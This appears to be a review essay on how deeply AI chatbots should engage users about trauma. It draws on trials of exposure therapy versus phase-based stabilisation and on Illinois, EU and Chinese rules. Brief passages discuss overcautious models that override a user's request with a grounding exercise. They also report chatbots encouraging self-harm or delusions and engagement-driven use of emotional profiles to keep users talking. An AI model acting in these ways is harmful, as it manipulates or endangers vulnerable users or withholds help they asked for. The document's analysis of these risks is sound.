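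That correlation doesn't show whether the beliefs cause the caution. Farrell, Deacon and colleagues (2013), in *Do negative beliefs about exposure therapy cause its suboptimal delivery?*, tested this by inducing negative beliefs in some participants. Those participants chose less frightening tasks and tried harder to keep the client's anxiety down than participants who held positive beliefs. So believing that clients are fragile can make a helper more cautious, whatever the client is like. Farrell and colleagues infer that clients may do worse as a result, but the experiment was about how people deliver the treatment. Meyer, Kelly and Deacon (2020), in *Therapist beliefs about exposure therapy implementation*, recommend that training address the belief that clients need this protection.

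Some of the caution is reasonable. *Confronting trauma as a team* cites a review in which clinicians most often named lack of training as their barrier to using evidence-based PTSD treatments. A clinician untrained in exposure therapy is right to hesitate, and a chatbot's developer might say the same of a model untested for this work.

Experience seems to reduce the fear. *Intensive trauma-focused treatment for PTSD and Complex PTSD in a public clinic* describes a programme that all the patients completed, although several therapists had little experience of trauma-focused treatment. Therapists and ward staff appeared less avoidant afterwards. In *Educational, but demanding*, therapists seem to have gained confidence from seeing patients with complicated histories tolerate the work, though sharing patients with colleagues also lightened the burden. *Understanding stakeholder views on dialectical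 behavior therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* found that therapists had avoided addressing trauma for fear of raising the risk of suicide. The treatment includes trauma-focused exposure, and therapists valued having a secure framework for approaching trauma, which may partly explain why they could stop avoiding it.

*Making meaning of trauma in psychosis* found that even people who were willing to confront their trauma had difficulty finding clinicians who would help them. *How is trauma-focused therapy experienced by adults with PTSD?*, a review of nine qualitative studies, reports that many patients were highly distressed during treatment and thought about leaving. Only a minority left, and most considered the hardship necessary for getting better. Their judgement deserves weight, although people who never agreed to start treatment might have said something different.

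### The charge of condescension

By this argument, an adult who asks an AI for a direct reading of their situation should get one. Suppose the man on the step writes, "I know I'm upset. Just tell me why you think this still gets to me." If the model answers with a grounding exercise, it overrules his account of his own mind based on a guess from a few lines of text. If that guess is wrong, the model has treated him like a frightened child when he asked a reasonable question.

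Such guesses can predictably overestimate fragility, because it is easy to assume that someone with a terrible history is fragile now. *Complex PTSD and phased treatment in refugees* (ter Heide, Mooren and Kleber, 2016) argues that clinicians delayed or withheld trauma-focused treatment for refugees because they assumed that survivors of war or torture would have complex PTSD and be overwhelmed by their memories. Yet in a sample of 61 refugees seeking treatment in Norway, a validated interview identified complex PTSD in only 16%. Studies using unvalidated questionnaires gave much higher figures, which ter Heide and colleagues think are probably inflated. A model that became more guarded whenever a user mentioned abuse or torture would repeat the clinicians' error.

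The charge also weakens the best argument for pacing, which is that an unnecessary check adds only one message. Drožđek and Rodenburg summarise the critics' worry that delaying memory work can demoralise patients by implying that they cannot handle their memories. If so, checking on someone who is fine does some harm. But that worry concerns a phase of treatment lasting weeks or months, and one calming reply presumably does much less damage. A brief question before an answer is also less condescending than a refusal to answer.

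Respecting the man's request for an interpretation doesn't make the model's interpretation correct, either, because it is based only on what he has typed about his father. The model could treat him as an adult by answering directly, while making its uncertainty clear: "My guess is that it still hurts because nobody came to get you. You'd know better than I would."

### Distress alone is no reason to hold back

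The strong version of the argument against holding back is that a person's state should never affect how deep the conversation goes. The weaker version is that distress alone is no reason to hold back, though other things about the person's state might be. The clinicians who argue against delay support only the weaker version.

*Ten misconceptions*, for example, describes clinicians who usually begin work on the memory in the second session but change the order or intensity for particular patients.

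| What the therapist finds | What the therapist does |
|---|---|
| Severe symptoms or poor sleep | Goes ahead with the memory work |
| An unsettled life, such as a house move or court case | Generally goes ahead if the patient agrees and feels able |
| A risk of harm to the patient or others | Deals with the risk first |
| Strong dissociation | Teaches the patient to tell reminders of the trauma from the trauma itself, and usually starts with a written account |
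| Intense shame | Often works on the beliefs behind the shame first |

For patients who dissociate, the therapist can also make the memory less immersive by asking them to keep their eyes open and speak in the past tense. If a patient shows signs of losing touch with the room, the therapist quickly brings their attention back. These techniques are a form of titration, and they come from therapists who reject a compulsory stabilisation phase.

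In their 2019 article, de Jongh and colleagues make similar concessions. EMDR requires the patient to be in contact with the memory, and a patient who has shut down needs something else first, which may include stabilisation. They want therapists to monitor patients between sessions and offer support where necessary. They also admit that people who volunteer for trials of trauma-focused treatment may be readier for it than those who don't. Van Vliet and colleagues excluded people who needed immediate help for suicide risk and people who were still being abused, so their trial can't show that such people should start treatment with their traumatic memories.

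Drožđek and Rodenburg often recommend trauma-focused work, but some of their patients had got worse after earlier attempts at it. They suspect that some therapists followed a protocol "mindlessly" and overburdened patients who could not deal with strong emotion at the time.

On the weaker claim, the man on the step could be in tears and still get a direct answer, as long as he is following the conversation and wants one. A fear score like Mind Companion's measures how distressed he is, so a high score should not hold the model back by itself. The model would need another sign to hold back, such as him writing about the step as if he were still sitting on it.

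## The cases for a fixed limit and for letting the user choose

A developer may doubt that any model can tell from a few lines of text whether a user is steady, panicking or numb. Setting a fixed limit on emotional depth and letting the user choose the depth are both meant to avoid the need to guess.

### The fixed limit

A model with a fixed limit would reflect the man's story back to him, perhaps ask a simple question, and help him get to sleep. It might suggest a therapist if the memory kept coming back. It would not offer a theory about his father, even if he asked for one calmly in the afternoon.

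Advocates of a fixed limit point out that a chatbot starts with only what the user types, while a therapist has usually asked about a client's history, symptoms and safety before interpreting anything. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) reports no consensus that chatbots have the qualifications mental health care requires. These include knowing the limits of one's knowledge, understanding a person's history, reading non-verbal cues and assessing risk.

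Chatbots also lack follow-up. A therapist who offers a clumsy interpretation can see its effect at the next session and try to repair any damage, but the man might never return to the chatbot. The association's own advice could make follow-up harder, because the association wants developers to limit a chatbot's memory so that users don't imagine a continuous relationship.

Licensed therapists are also held accountable by a code of ethics and a state board. In *A Trauma-Informed Perspective on the Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, the trauma therapist Brickel objects that people harmed by an AI's advice have no recourse. But *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a California law of October 2025 that lets users sue for damages, although it may cover only AI companions and not general chatbots. Laws can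 provide the missing accountability, but they can't enable a text-only model to see the man's face.

Brickel also makes the bigger claim that trauma heals only through contact with another human nervous system. The essay offers no evidence for this and ends by inviting readers to contact Brickel's practice. Its practical advice is more useful, which is to limit AI to jobs that don't depend on reading a client's body, such as mood tracking, reminders to practise grounding exercises, and some company in lonely moments.

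The American Psychological Association says chatbots should not replace a qualified provider but may be suitable as an addition to continuing therapy. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* describes later guidance in which the association accepts AI for organising thoughts, exploring evidence-based coping strategies and preparing for appointments. This advice sets no rule about emotional depth and does not forbid a client from discussing a memory with a chatbot between sessions, particularly if the therapist knows about it. A fixed limit is one way to apply the advice, but it is stricter than what the association has asked for.

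The advice also rests mostly on a lack of evidence. The association cites studies in which purpose-built mental health tools reduced stress, loneliness and depression, but it says research on general chatbots can't yet support strong conclusions. It also cites cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or delusional thinking. Those are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that a tentative interpretation of a childhood memory does harm.

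A fixed limit has the practical advantage of being testable. Developers can give a model a thousand painful stories and count how often it proposes a hidden cause. Some replies would be hard to classify, since even psychologists agreed only moderately on what counts as an interpretation. Deciding which conversations the limit covers is harder. The man never uses the word "trauma" and says the evening was nothing. A rule triggered by that word would miss him, while a rule covering all unhappy childhood memories would stop someone from asking why they still hate piano lessons.

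Shallow support can also harm some people. The association warns that chatbots can reinforce reassurance-seeking, worry and rumination in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A model that is only allowed to comfort users could give the same person the same reassurance every night.

### What the Illinois law restricts

Illinois banned AI therapy on 1 August 2025, with immediate effect. *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025) reports that legislators passed the ban almost unanimously, partly in response to news stories about therapy chatbots that gave inaccurate or harmful recommendations. According to *States Ban AI-Driven Treatments for Mental Health*, Illinois was the second state to do so, after Nevada.

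The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

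The clause on detecting emotions therefore binds therapists but not a technology company whose general chatbot estimates a client's fear at home. An Illinois psychologist could not let Mind Companion score the same client's fear, even under close supervision, because the Act makes no exception for clients who agree. This is a strange result for anyone who favours a fixed limit, since a supervised clinic is where someone could check the estimate and follow it up.

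A general chatbot could still break the Act's other main rule if it counts as offering therapy. The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. An app that advertises an AI therapist clearly fits this definition. A general assistant that answers the man kindly is harder to classify, because "improve" is broad. The Act exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, which suggests that legislators cared a good deal about how a provider describes its service.

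The Act's restrictions do not depend on emotional depth. Its definition of therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting, so a clinic's chatbot would break the law whether it comforted a client or interpreted the client's childhood. Like the fixed-limit view, the law leaves therapy to people, but it does not set a limit that allows shallow, supportive conversation, as a developer might for a general model.

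### When there is no therapist

Leaving trauma work to human providers helps only people who can reach one. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that many can't, because there are too few providers and treatment costs too much. It adds that a chatbot may be the only private outlet some young people have.

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots for support and reported diagnoses such as depression, anxiety and PTSD. One participant faced a wait of at least four months during a family conflict and had nobody else to talk to. The paper cites a median wait of 45 days between referral and a second appointment, and a tenth of patients wait about 251 days or longer. Purohit and Heuer consider it rational to use an imperfect tool while waiting.

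Advice to use a chatbot only alongside therapy doesn't help someone on that waiting list much. But the shortage doesn't mean a chatbot should do the therapist's job. Without a therapist, the man needs help more and has nobody to notice if the chatbot's help goes wrong. Most of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed found chatbots useful for mild or moderate distress but inadequate for crises and trauma, and they wanted guidelines rather than a ban. The association lists whether AI can safely support people on long waiting lists as a research question.

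How much the man loses under a fixed limit depends on how developers write it. If he can still tell the whole story and the model can ask about it, he loses only the model's guess about what the story means. But if the model changes the subject whenever his father comes up, he also loses the contact with the memory that advocates of exposure think he needs.

### Letting the user choose

User choice needs the model to describe what it could do, ask how far to go, offer a way to stop, and then follow the answer. To the man on the step it might write:

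> You sat out there until dark, and it's keeping you up. We could talk about that evening, which might stir it up more. I could tell you why I think it still hurts, though I'd be guessing. Or we could leave it and try to get you some sleep. Which would you like? You can say "stop" any time and I'll drop it.

The offer includes a drawback of talking and a warning about the interpretation, so he has some idea of what he is agreeing to. He can choose to leave the memory alone as easily as he can choose to discuss it. If he wants the guess, the model gives him one and gets his view of it before going further. If he says stop, it stops without requiring an explanation.

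The reply is also short, at about 60 words. Some of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed found long replies hard to take in when they were anxious, and one said the replies were sometimes more than their brain could comprehend. A model that listed eight options with a paragraph on each would give the man more options but make it harder for him to choose.

The same interviews are the best evidence here that people want this kind of control. Several participants valued setting the pace and scope of a conversation. One liked typing at their own speed and having time to find the words. Another said a chatbot would leave alone anything they didn't want to discuss. A third described turning down advice and asking for something else. Some contrasted this with therapy, where they could feel pressured when speaking or a session could drift off the subject.

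The sample was small, and all 20 participants had been in therapy before, so they had some idea of what a conversation about a painful memory involves. Purohit and Heuer excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and they didn't interview anyone who had decided against using a chatbot. One participant thought that people who had never had therapy shouldn't consult ChatGPT at all. The man on the step may never have had therapy, so the model would have to explain more to him about what each choice might feel like.

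### Choosing while distressed

Purohit and Heuer call the control their participants described "an illusion of control". They argue that a person in distress can choose where a conversation goes without benefiting from the choice. Therapists decide whether to stay on a subject by weighing the goals of treatment, the client's state at that moment and small changes in behaviour. The researchers' worry is reasonable, but it is an interpretation, and they did not measure whether people who steered their own conversations ended up better or worse off.

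Users can choose badly by asking for too much. Purohit and Heuer warn that endlessly dissecting one's thoughts can leave a person more entangled in them. A model can respect the man's choice without supplying explanations indefinitely. After one or two, it could point out that they are repeating themselves and ask whether this is helping.

He might also choose too little depth. If he picks sleep every night for a year, an advocate of exposure would call it avoidance, although Cloitre's defence of patients who decline exposure applies to him too. A model with access to earlier conversations could mention once that he keeps putting the subject off, then let him decide.

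The objection is most serious when people don't notice their own state. A man who has gone numb may type "sure, whatever" to any offer, and a stop word won't help him if he can't tell that he needs it. One participant made a similar point about people who are suicidal and lack the insight to accept help. User choice therefore needs an exception for crises, which brings back some of the guessing that user choice was meant to avoid.

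For less severe states, the participants wanted short scales or check-in questions before advice, so that a chatbot could match the depth of its reply to how they were. One complained that ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind", whereas a clinician would start with a questionnaire. The model might ask the man how upset he is on a scale from 0 to 10 and, to catch numbness, whether he feels present in the room or far away. It would then adjust to his own report of his state.

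Another weakness of letting the user choose is that the wording of the offer can push them towards one option. "We could get to the root of this" sounds braver than "we could leave it", and a tired user may accept whichever option comes first. Developers would have to test different wordings and orders to see how much they affect the user's choice.

Overruling the man would still be justified only if the model could assess his state more accurately than he can, which may not be possible from text. His distress is a good reason to ask him again after a few messages and to keep each step small, but a much weaker reason to ignore his answer.

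### Consent, stored profiles and manipulation

Estimating someone's emotions raises ethical problems even when the estimate is right. The man chose to tell the model about the step, but he didn't choose to disclose that his fear stood at 0.80, and he may not know that the model keeps such a figure. The American Psychological Association wants lawmakers to establish a right to "mental privacy" that would protect data AI can use to infer a person's mental or emotional state without their conscious disclosure. It also wants developers to detect and interrupt harmful conversations, which is difficult without some inference. The two requests are compatible if a model may estimate a user's state for safety but the developer may not keep or sell the result.

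The Illinois Act defines consent strictly, but the definition applies only to therapists who use AI in sessions they record or transcribe. Consent must be specific, informed, written and revocable, and accepting broad terms of use doesn't count. A chatbot developer could borrow this standard by offering a separate setting that explains what the model estimates, why, and how long the result is kept. Users could decide when they sign up, which is a better time than late at night.

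Inferring a user's emotional state and storing that estimate are separate decisions. An estimate used only to pace one conversation is not needed after the conversation ends. Mind Companion keeps a long-term emotional state across sessions, which may help a clinician but also leaves a record of guesses that the user didn't make and may not be able to correct. Deleting the estimates would solve only part of the problem, because anyone who has the transcript can run the analysis again.

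Users seem to give privacy less thought than it deserves. Purohit and Heuer's participants said little about it, and one had told ChatGPT things he had withheld from his therapist, even though the law generally requires therapists to keep such things confidential. Some protected themselves by leaving out personal details. That might hide their identity from a stranger reading the transcript, but it does little against a company that links the conversation to an account. One participant liked the chatbot's memory but wanted to choose what it kept.

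An emotional profile is also useful to someone who wants to manipulate the user. If a system can tell when the man is frightened and alone, its operator can use that moment to slow the conversation down, or to keep him talking and sell him a subscription. He can't see which purpose the estimate serves. The American Psychological Association notes that developers often engineer chatbots for maximum engagement, which makes this risk plausible. Keeping the estimates away from advertising, sales and engagement targets would reduce it. Letting the user choose removes the hidden score, which is one source of the problem, but a company could still word the choices it offers to prolong the conversation.

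### The EU's AI Act and inference from text

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but its definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice patterns. In its summary of the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, the law firm CMS lists systems that infer emotions from written text, without biometric data, as an example outside the Act's ban on emotion recognition. The ban also applies only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

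Since 2 August 2026, a broader duty has applied under Article 50: according to the European Commission, those who deploy emotion recognition tools must inform the people exposed to them. The Act's definition of these tools requires biometric data, so those who deploy a chatbot that estimates the man's fear from his words alone do not appear to have to tell him that it does this. He must still be told that he is dealing with an AI, and the EU's data protection law still governs how a company handles his personal data.

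The boundary depends on the signal, not on how intimate the inference is. ER-EDF labels emotion from the sound of a voice, so it would probably count as emotion recognition. Mind Companion also takes speech as input but scores the transcript, so it may not count. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission's guidelines also cover inferring emotions from keystrokes. A developer who tried to detect distress from the man's typing speed and pauses could therefore face duties that don't arise from reading what he wrote.

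### China's rules on human-like AI services

China came close to requiring what advocates of pacing want. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, a draft regulation from December 2025 would have required providers of human-like AI services to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, while protecting users' privacy, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction.

The final Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, no longer instruct providers to assess users' emotions. Article 13 requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy, according to シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation of the Measures. When providers discover extreme emotional swings, they must generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. Providers therefore have no express duty to score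 every user's feelings, but they can hardly discover extreme swings without monitoring for them. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that providers' safety assessments must cover how they identify users in extreme situations.

This duty applies only once a user's distress passes a threshold. Below that threshold, the Measures don't specify how deep a conversation may go. If a very distressed user asks for an interpretation, the provider can't simply follow the user's wishes, because it must also provide calming content, but the Measures don't require the model to refuse the interpretation.

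Many chatbots may fall outside these rules, which cover services that simulate human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and question-answering services that don't do this are excluded. An assistant that someone uses for both spreadsheets and grief is hard to classify. Singer and Sheehan describe a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were still a draft. A conversation would fall under the rules if it met any two of three criteria: the system has emotion recognition switched on, the results affect its replies, and it shows a structured empathetic style. A model that paced its replies by inferred state would meet the first two by design, while a warm model with a fixed limit might meet only one. Such a test would give companies a reason to avoid inferring users' emotional states at all.

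Other parts of the Measures protect the user's choice. Users must be able to leave by a keyword or voice command, and the provider may not keep them talking. The exit command resembles the stop word offered to the man, but it ends the whole service, not just the subject. Users can also copy and delete their chat records, and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists bans on inducing emotional dependence and on manipulating users emotionally into unreasonable decisions.

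Countries also differ in how they weigh user choice against protection. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft with laws in New York and California. It finds that the American laws let users decide the form and direction of an intimate relationship with AI and intervene only in extremes such as suicide, while China's approach starts from the user's vulnerability. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) goes further towards protection. It criticises the final Measures for using a single standard to define vulnerable groups and proposes adding a person's mental state. Providers would then need to find out what that state is, by asking users or inferring it.

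## Does preparing patients first improve trauma treatment?

Since 2002, trials have tested the disputed claim that patients cope better with their traumatic memories if they first learn to manage their emotions. These trials mostly involved adults with PTSD from childhood abuse. In direct comparisons, patients who prepared this way first did about as well as patients who went straight to the memory.

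### Skills training, prolonged exposure and EMDR

Most of these trials prepare patients with Skills Training in Affective and Interpersonal Regulation (STAIR), which Marylene Cloitre and colleagues designed. It usually takes eight sessions. Four teach patients to recognise and manage their feelings and to tolerate distress, and four deal with relationships, including how to be assertive. Patients practise the skills between sessions but do not work on the traumatic memory.

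In prolonged exposure, patients repeatedly recount their most disturbing memories aloud, listen to recordings of these accounts every day between sessions, and approach reminders of the trauma in daily life. EMDR pairs recall with guided eye movements. In both treatments, patients begin recalling the trauma within the first few sessions.

### Cloitre's trials of 2002 and 2010

Cloitre's 2002 trial compared STAIR followed by exposure with a waiting list, in women who had experienced childhood abuse. According to *Phase-based treatment versus immediate trauma-focused treatment*, depression, anxiety and control of anger improved during the STAIR skills training, but PTSD symptoms and dissociation improved only once exposure began. Dropout was 29% in the treatment group and 11% on the waiting list. Patients improved more with the combination than on the waiting list, but the trial couldn't show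 whether the skills training helped them with the exposure, because no group had exposure without it.

In a larger trial in 2010, Cloitre's team tried to separate the effects of the two parts. They assigned 104 women with PTSD from childhood abuse to one of three treatments, each lasting 16 weekly sessions. Two of the treatments included supportive counselling, in which the patient chose which current problems to discuss and the therapist avoided both skills training and the traumatic memories.

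| First eight sessions | Last eight sessions | Dropped out | Free of PTSD through the six-month follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills training | Exposure | 15% | 55% |
| Skills training | Supportive counselling | 26% | 37% |
| Supportive counselling | Exposure | 39% | 21% |

The women who had skills training and then exposure also kept improving after treatment ended. None of them got measurably worse during the follow-up, while five of the women who had counselling and then exposure did.

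The weak comparison limits how far these results support preparation. The women in the counselling-and-exposure group spent eight weeks in sessions that excluded their memories, then had only eight sessions of exposure. As van Vliet and colleagues point out, nobody in the trial received exposure alone, so the trial can't show that preparation improves on standard treatment. It may only show that eight weeks of skills training help more than eight weeks of supportive conversation.

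Of the 13 women (39%) who dropped out of the group that had counselling before exposure, nine left during the counselling, before anyone had asked them to revisit a memory. The dropout rate is therefore weak evidence that unprepared patients can't bear exposure. Four women left during exposure, compared with one in the group that had learned skills first. This favours preparation, but the difference is only three people.

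The 2010 trial still influences how researchers read the evidence. Katalan, Unterrainer and Gelo (2026), in *Psychotherapy for complex post-traumatic stress disorder*, recommend starting with stabilisation when the aim is to improve emotion regulation and relationships. They describe the 2010 comparison group as having received prolonged exposure alone, which makes the trial look like the missing direct test. They also cite a review of reviews in which phase-based treatments did better than single-phase ones. That review is more relevant, but its comparison may combine separate trials with different patients, which was also the weakness of Cloitre's 2015 comparison of eight treatments.

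### IMPACT: skills training in place of half the exposure

The first direct comparison was a Dutch trial called IMPACT, reported in *Effect of Prolonged Exposure, intensified Prolonged Exposure and STAIR plus Prolonged Exposure* (Oprel, Hoeboer and colleagues, 2021). The trial assigned 149 adults with PTSD from childhood abuse to weekly exposure, intensive exposure, or skills training (STAIR) followed by exposure. Cloitre was one of the researchers and helped supervise the skills training, so poor delivery is unlikely to explain the results.

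Interviewers who did not know which treatment a patient had received scored PTSD symptoms from 0 to 80.

| | Weekly exposure | Intensive exposure | Skills, then exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 48 | 51 | 50 |
| Treatment | 16 exposure sessions in 16 weeks | 12 exposure sessions in 4 weeks, then 2 more | 8 skills and 8 exposure sessions in 16 weeks |
| Score at the start | 41.3 | 39.4 | 43.5 |
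| Score at week 4 | 33.1 | 25.8 | 37.6 |
| Score at week 16 | 17.8 | 18.3 | 21.5 |
| Score at one year | 19.9 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| No longer had PTSD | 48% | 59% | 58% |
| Dropped out | 29% | 27% | 18% |

All three groups improved greatly, by more than 1.6 standard deviations after one year (Cohen's *d*, for which 0.8 is usually considered large), with no significant difference between them. The intensive exposure group improved fastest at first, but its early lead over weekly exposure was significant only when patients rated their own symptoms. Dropout was no higher with three exposure sessions a week than with one. The lower dropout rate after skills training could easily be due to chance.

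IMPACT also tested the theory behind preparation, that patients need to regulate their emotions better before they can use memory work. Oprel and colleagues measured emotion regulation with a questionnaire where higher scores mean more difficulty. After four weeks, the skills group had completed all four sessions on managing emotion, but its average score had barely changed, from 117.5 to 116.9. The intensive exposure group's average fell from 114.0 to 95.8. That group had attended three times as many sessions by then, so the comparison is unfair to the skills training. Even so, many patients evidently became better at managing their emotions by working on their memories.

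The skills group had caught up after one year. Its average questionnaire score was 85.7, compared with 84.8 after intensive exposure and 93.2 after weekly exposure, though these differences were not significant either. The skills group also kept improving after treatment ended, while the weekly exposure group levelled off. This agrees with the delayed benefit in Cloitre's 2010 trial and is probably the best sign in IMPACT that skills training adds a benefit. Some patients in every group had further therapy during the second half of that year, which makes the late changes harder to interpret.

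In IMPACT, patients who learned skills did as well with eight exposure sessions as others did with up to 16. The skills may have made each session more effective, or eight sessions may be enough for many people. In the weekly exposure group, 23% finished early because their symptoms had stayed low for three weeks, which gives some support to the second explanation. But the trial can't establish which is right.

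### EMDR with and without extra preparation

Van Vliet's trial avoided this problem by adding preparation without reducing the number of EMDR sessions. All 121 patients could have up to 16 sessions of EMDR, and 57 of them first had eight sessions of STAIR. If preparation makes memory work more effective, those 57 should have done better than the others.

The prepared group did not do significantly better than the unprepared group on any measure. After treatment, 68.9% of the prepared group and 66.7% of the unprepared group no longer had PTSD. The prepared group's self-rated PTSD symptoms, beliefs about the trauma, and relationship problems did not start to improve until EMDR began. The delay in relationship improvement is surprising because half of STAIR, the preparatory treatment, is about relationships. Van Vliet and colleagues acknowledge that two sessions a week may have left patients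 too little time to practise.

Preparation did not keep more people in treatment. In the prepared group, 22.8% dropped out, compared with 17.2% of those who had EMDR alone. Ten people assigned to preparation left before treatment started, compared with one assigned to EMDR alone. Those ten seem to account for most of the 13 dropouts in the prepared group, so few people left because they found STAIR or EMDR unbearable. The longer treatment may have put some people off, but the numbers are small enough that chance could have played a large part.

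A later analysis of the same trial complicates this result. Van Vliet, Stant and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of the treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder*, estimated that nine months after the start, 83% of the prepared group were free of PTSD, compared with 64% of those who had EMDR alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1 to 39 percentage points, so the result is just short of statistical significance and is compatible with either no benefit or a very large one. The analysis covers only the 79 patients with enough data on costs and outcomes, who may not be typical of all 121.

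Costs to society were also higher for the prepared group, averaging €19,599 per patient over nine months compared with €13,501 for the other group. Treatment accounted for only about €750 of the difference. The rest came from costs such as hospital admissions, sheltered housing, informal care and lost work, which a few patients in crisis could raise considerably. Van Vliet and colleagues conclude that adding STAIR is not cost-effective. The extra sessions did add to treatment costs, but it is less clear that preparation caused the other costs.

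### Patients with complex PTSD

IMPACT and the EMDR trial recruited people with PTSD from childhood abuse, only some of whom had complex PTSD. In a Norwegian trial, all the participants had complex PTSD, the diagnosis for which clinicians most often recommend phases. Sele, Hoffart and colleagues (2023) describe the trial, held at the psychiatric hospital Modum Bad, in *Comparing phase-based treatment, prolonged exposure, and skills-training for Complex Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. According to Veeva's registry entry, *The Modum Bad Complex Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Study*, 96 inpatients were to receive ten weeks of prolonged exposure, ten weeks of STAIR, or 16 weeks of STAIR followed by work on the memory. In a 2026 meta-analysis, Li and colleagues count the trial among the recent ones in which phases brought no added benefit.

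The Norwegian trial is especially relevant because it also had a group that learned skills without doing any memory work. But it divided fewer than a hundred people among three treatments of different lengths, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for any of them.

A London clinic provides weaker evidence from ordinary practice. *The effectiveness of trauma-focused psychotherapy for complex post-traumatic stress disorder* (Melegkovits, Blumberg and colleagues, 2022) is a retrospective study of 59 patients with complex PTSD. Each had up to five sessions of stabilisation, then waited for trauma-focused treatment. Stabilisation and waiting together took more than a year on average, and PTSD symptoms did not change significantly in that time. During the trauma-focused treatment, symptoms fell by about 14 points on an 80-point scale. Seven patients got reliably worse during stabilisation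 and waiting, compared with two during the trauma-focused treatment.

That is a good argument against leaving people on a waiting list after a few coping sessions. It is weaker evidence about stabilisation, because a long wait could have undone any benefit and every patient had gone through stabilisation before starting work on the traumatic memory. The clinic also accepted only people who seemed ready to talk about their trauma without becoming severely dysregulated.

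### What works for young people

In *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 48 randomised trials with 6,017 children and adolescents, most of whom had lived through war, abuse, bereavement or displacement. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments that were never in the same trial if each was tested against the same alternative, such as a waiting list. Compared with no active treatment, trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) lowered PTSD symptoms by 1.06 standard deviations. Phase-based versions lowered them by 0.79, or by 1.12 when parents took part. These treatments did not differ significantly in how much they reduced symptoms or in how many young people stayed to the end.

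Li and colleagues then estimated the effect of each component of therapy, such as exposure, relaxation or education about trauma. They assumed that a therapy's effect is the sum of its components' effects, and compared therapies with different combinations to estimate each one separately. Of 18 components, only exposure had a clear effect on PTSD by itself, at 0.85 standard deviations.

This finding is less certain than it sounds. When Li and colleagues left out the trials with a high risk of bias, no single component had a clear effect. The direct and indirect comparisons in the network also disagreed overall, though a closer check did not find where. The model included data only on whether a therapy had a component, not when, so it could not distinguish teaching skills before exposure from teaching them afterwards. The evidence on phases therefore comes from the comparison of whole treatments.

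In the same analysis, a combination of training in managing emotions, education about trauma and the general benefits of a helping relationship reduced PTSD symptoms by 0.97 standard deviations, although the credible interval almost reached zero. *Stabilization interventions in the treatment of traumatized refugees* also reports nine studies in which people who received stabilising support had fewer PTSD symptoms than people who received usual care or waited for treatment. So coping skills can be worth learning even if they don't improve later memory work.

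That matters where memory work isn't available. *The Impact of a Brief Psycho-Education and Skills Intervention on Trauma Symptoms* notes that prisons may not be able to offer specialist trauma treatment. The choice is then between skills training and nothing, which the trials of preparation don't address. Someone who has only a chatbot may be in a similar position.

### Who might still need preparation

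A trial could find no average difference between treatments even if preparation helps some patients and delays others. Complex PTSD was the obvious way to tell these patients apart, since trouble regulating emotion is part of the diagnosis. *Does complex PTSD predict or moderate treatment outcomes* (Hoeboer, de Klein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in IMPACT, where 54% of patients met the criteria. Those patients started with more severe symptoms and more additional disorders. But complex PTSD did not predict how much a patient would improve, and patients who had it did not do better with skills training than with exposure alone.

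Hoeboer, Oprel and colleagues (2021), in *Personalization of Treatment for Patients with Childhood-Abuse-Related Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, searched the same trial more widely, using 24 facts about each patient. They built one model to predict improvement with either form of exposure and another for skills training followed by exposure. They then calculated an index for each patient:

advantage of exposure = predicted improvement with exposure − predicted improvement with skills then exposure

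A positive number means the patient should go straight to the memory. About half the patients had by chance received the treatment the index recommended. They improved by 23.0 points on the PTSD interview, compared with 18.9 points for the rest, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations.

The index was less likely to recommend skills training for people with poor emotion regulation, the opposite of what advocates of preparation would expect. In the group that had skills training, each additional ten points of difficulty with emotion regulation predicted about one point less improvement. The final model for exposure alone did not include emotion regulation, but in that model depression and a lack of social support predicted worse results. Hoeboer and colleagues note that this conflicts with an earlier analysis of Cloitre's 2010 trial, in which people whose regulation was poor relative to their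 other symptoms did better with STAIR. The comparison group in that trial had counselling before exposure, which may explain the conflict.

None of this is ready to guide treatment. Only 50 patients had skills training, and Hoeboer and colleagues chose their predictors and tested the index on the same patients, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. They call for a test on new patients. If a model built on interviews and questionnaires can't yet reliably predict who needs preparation, a chatbot is unlikely to work it out from a few messages.

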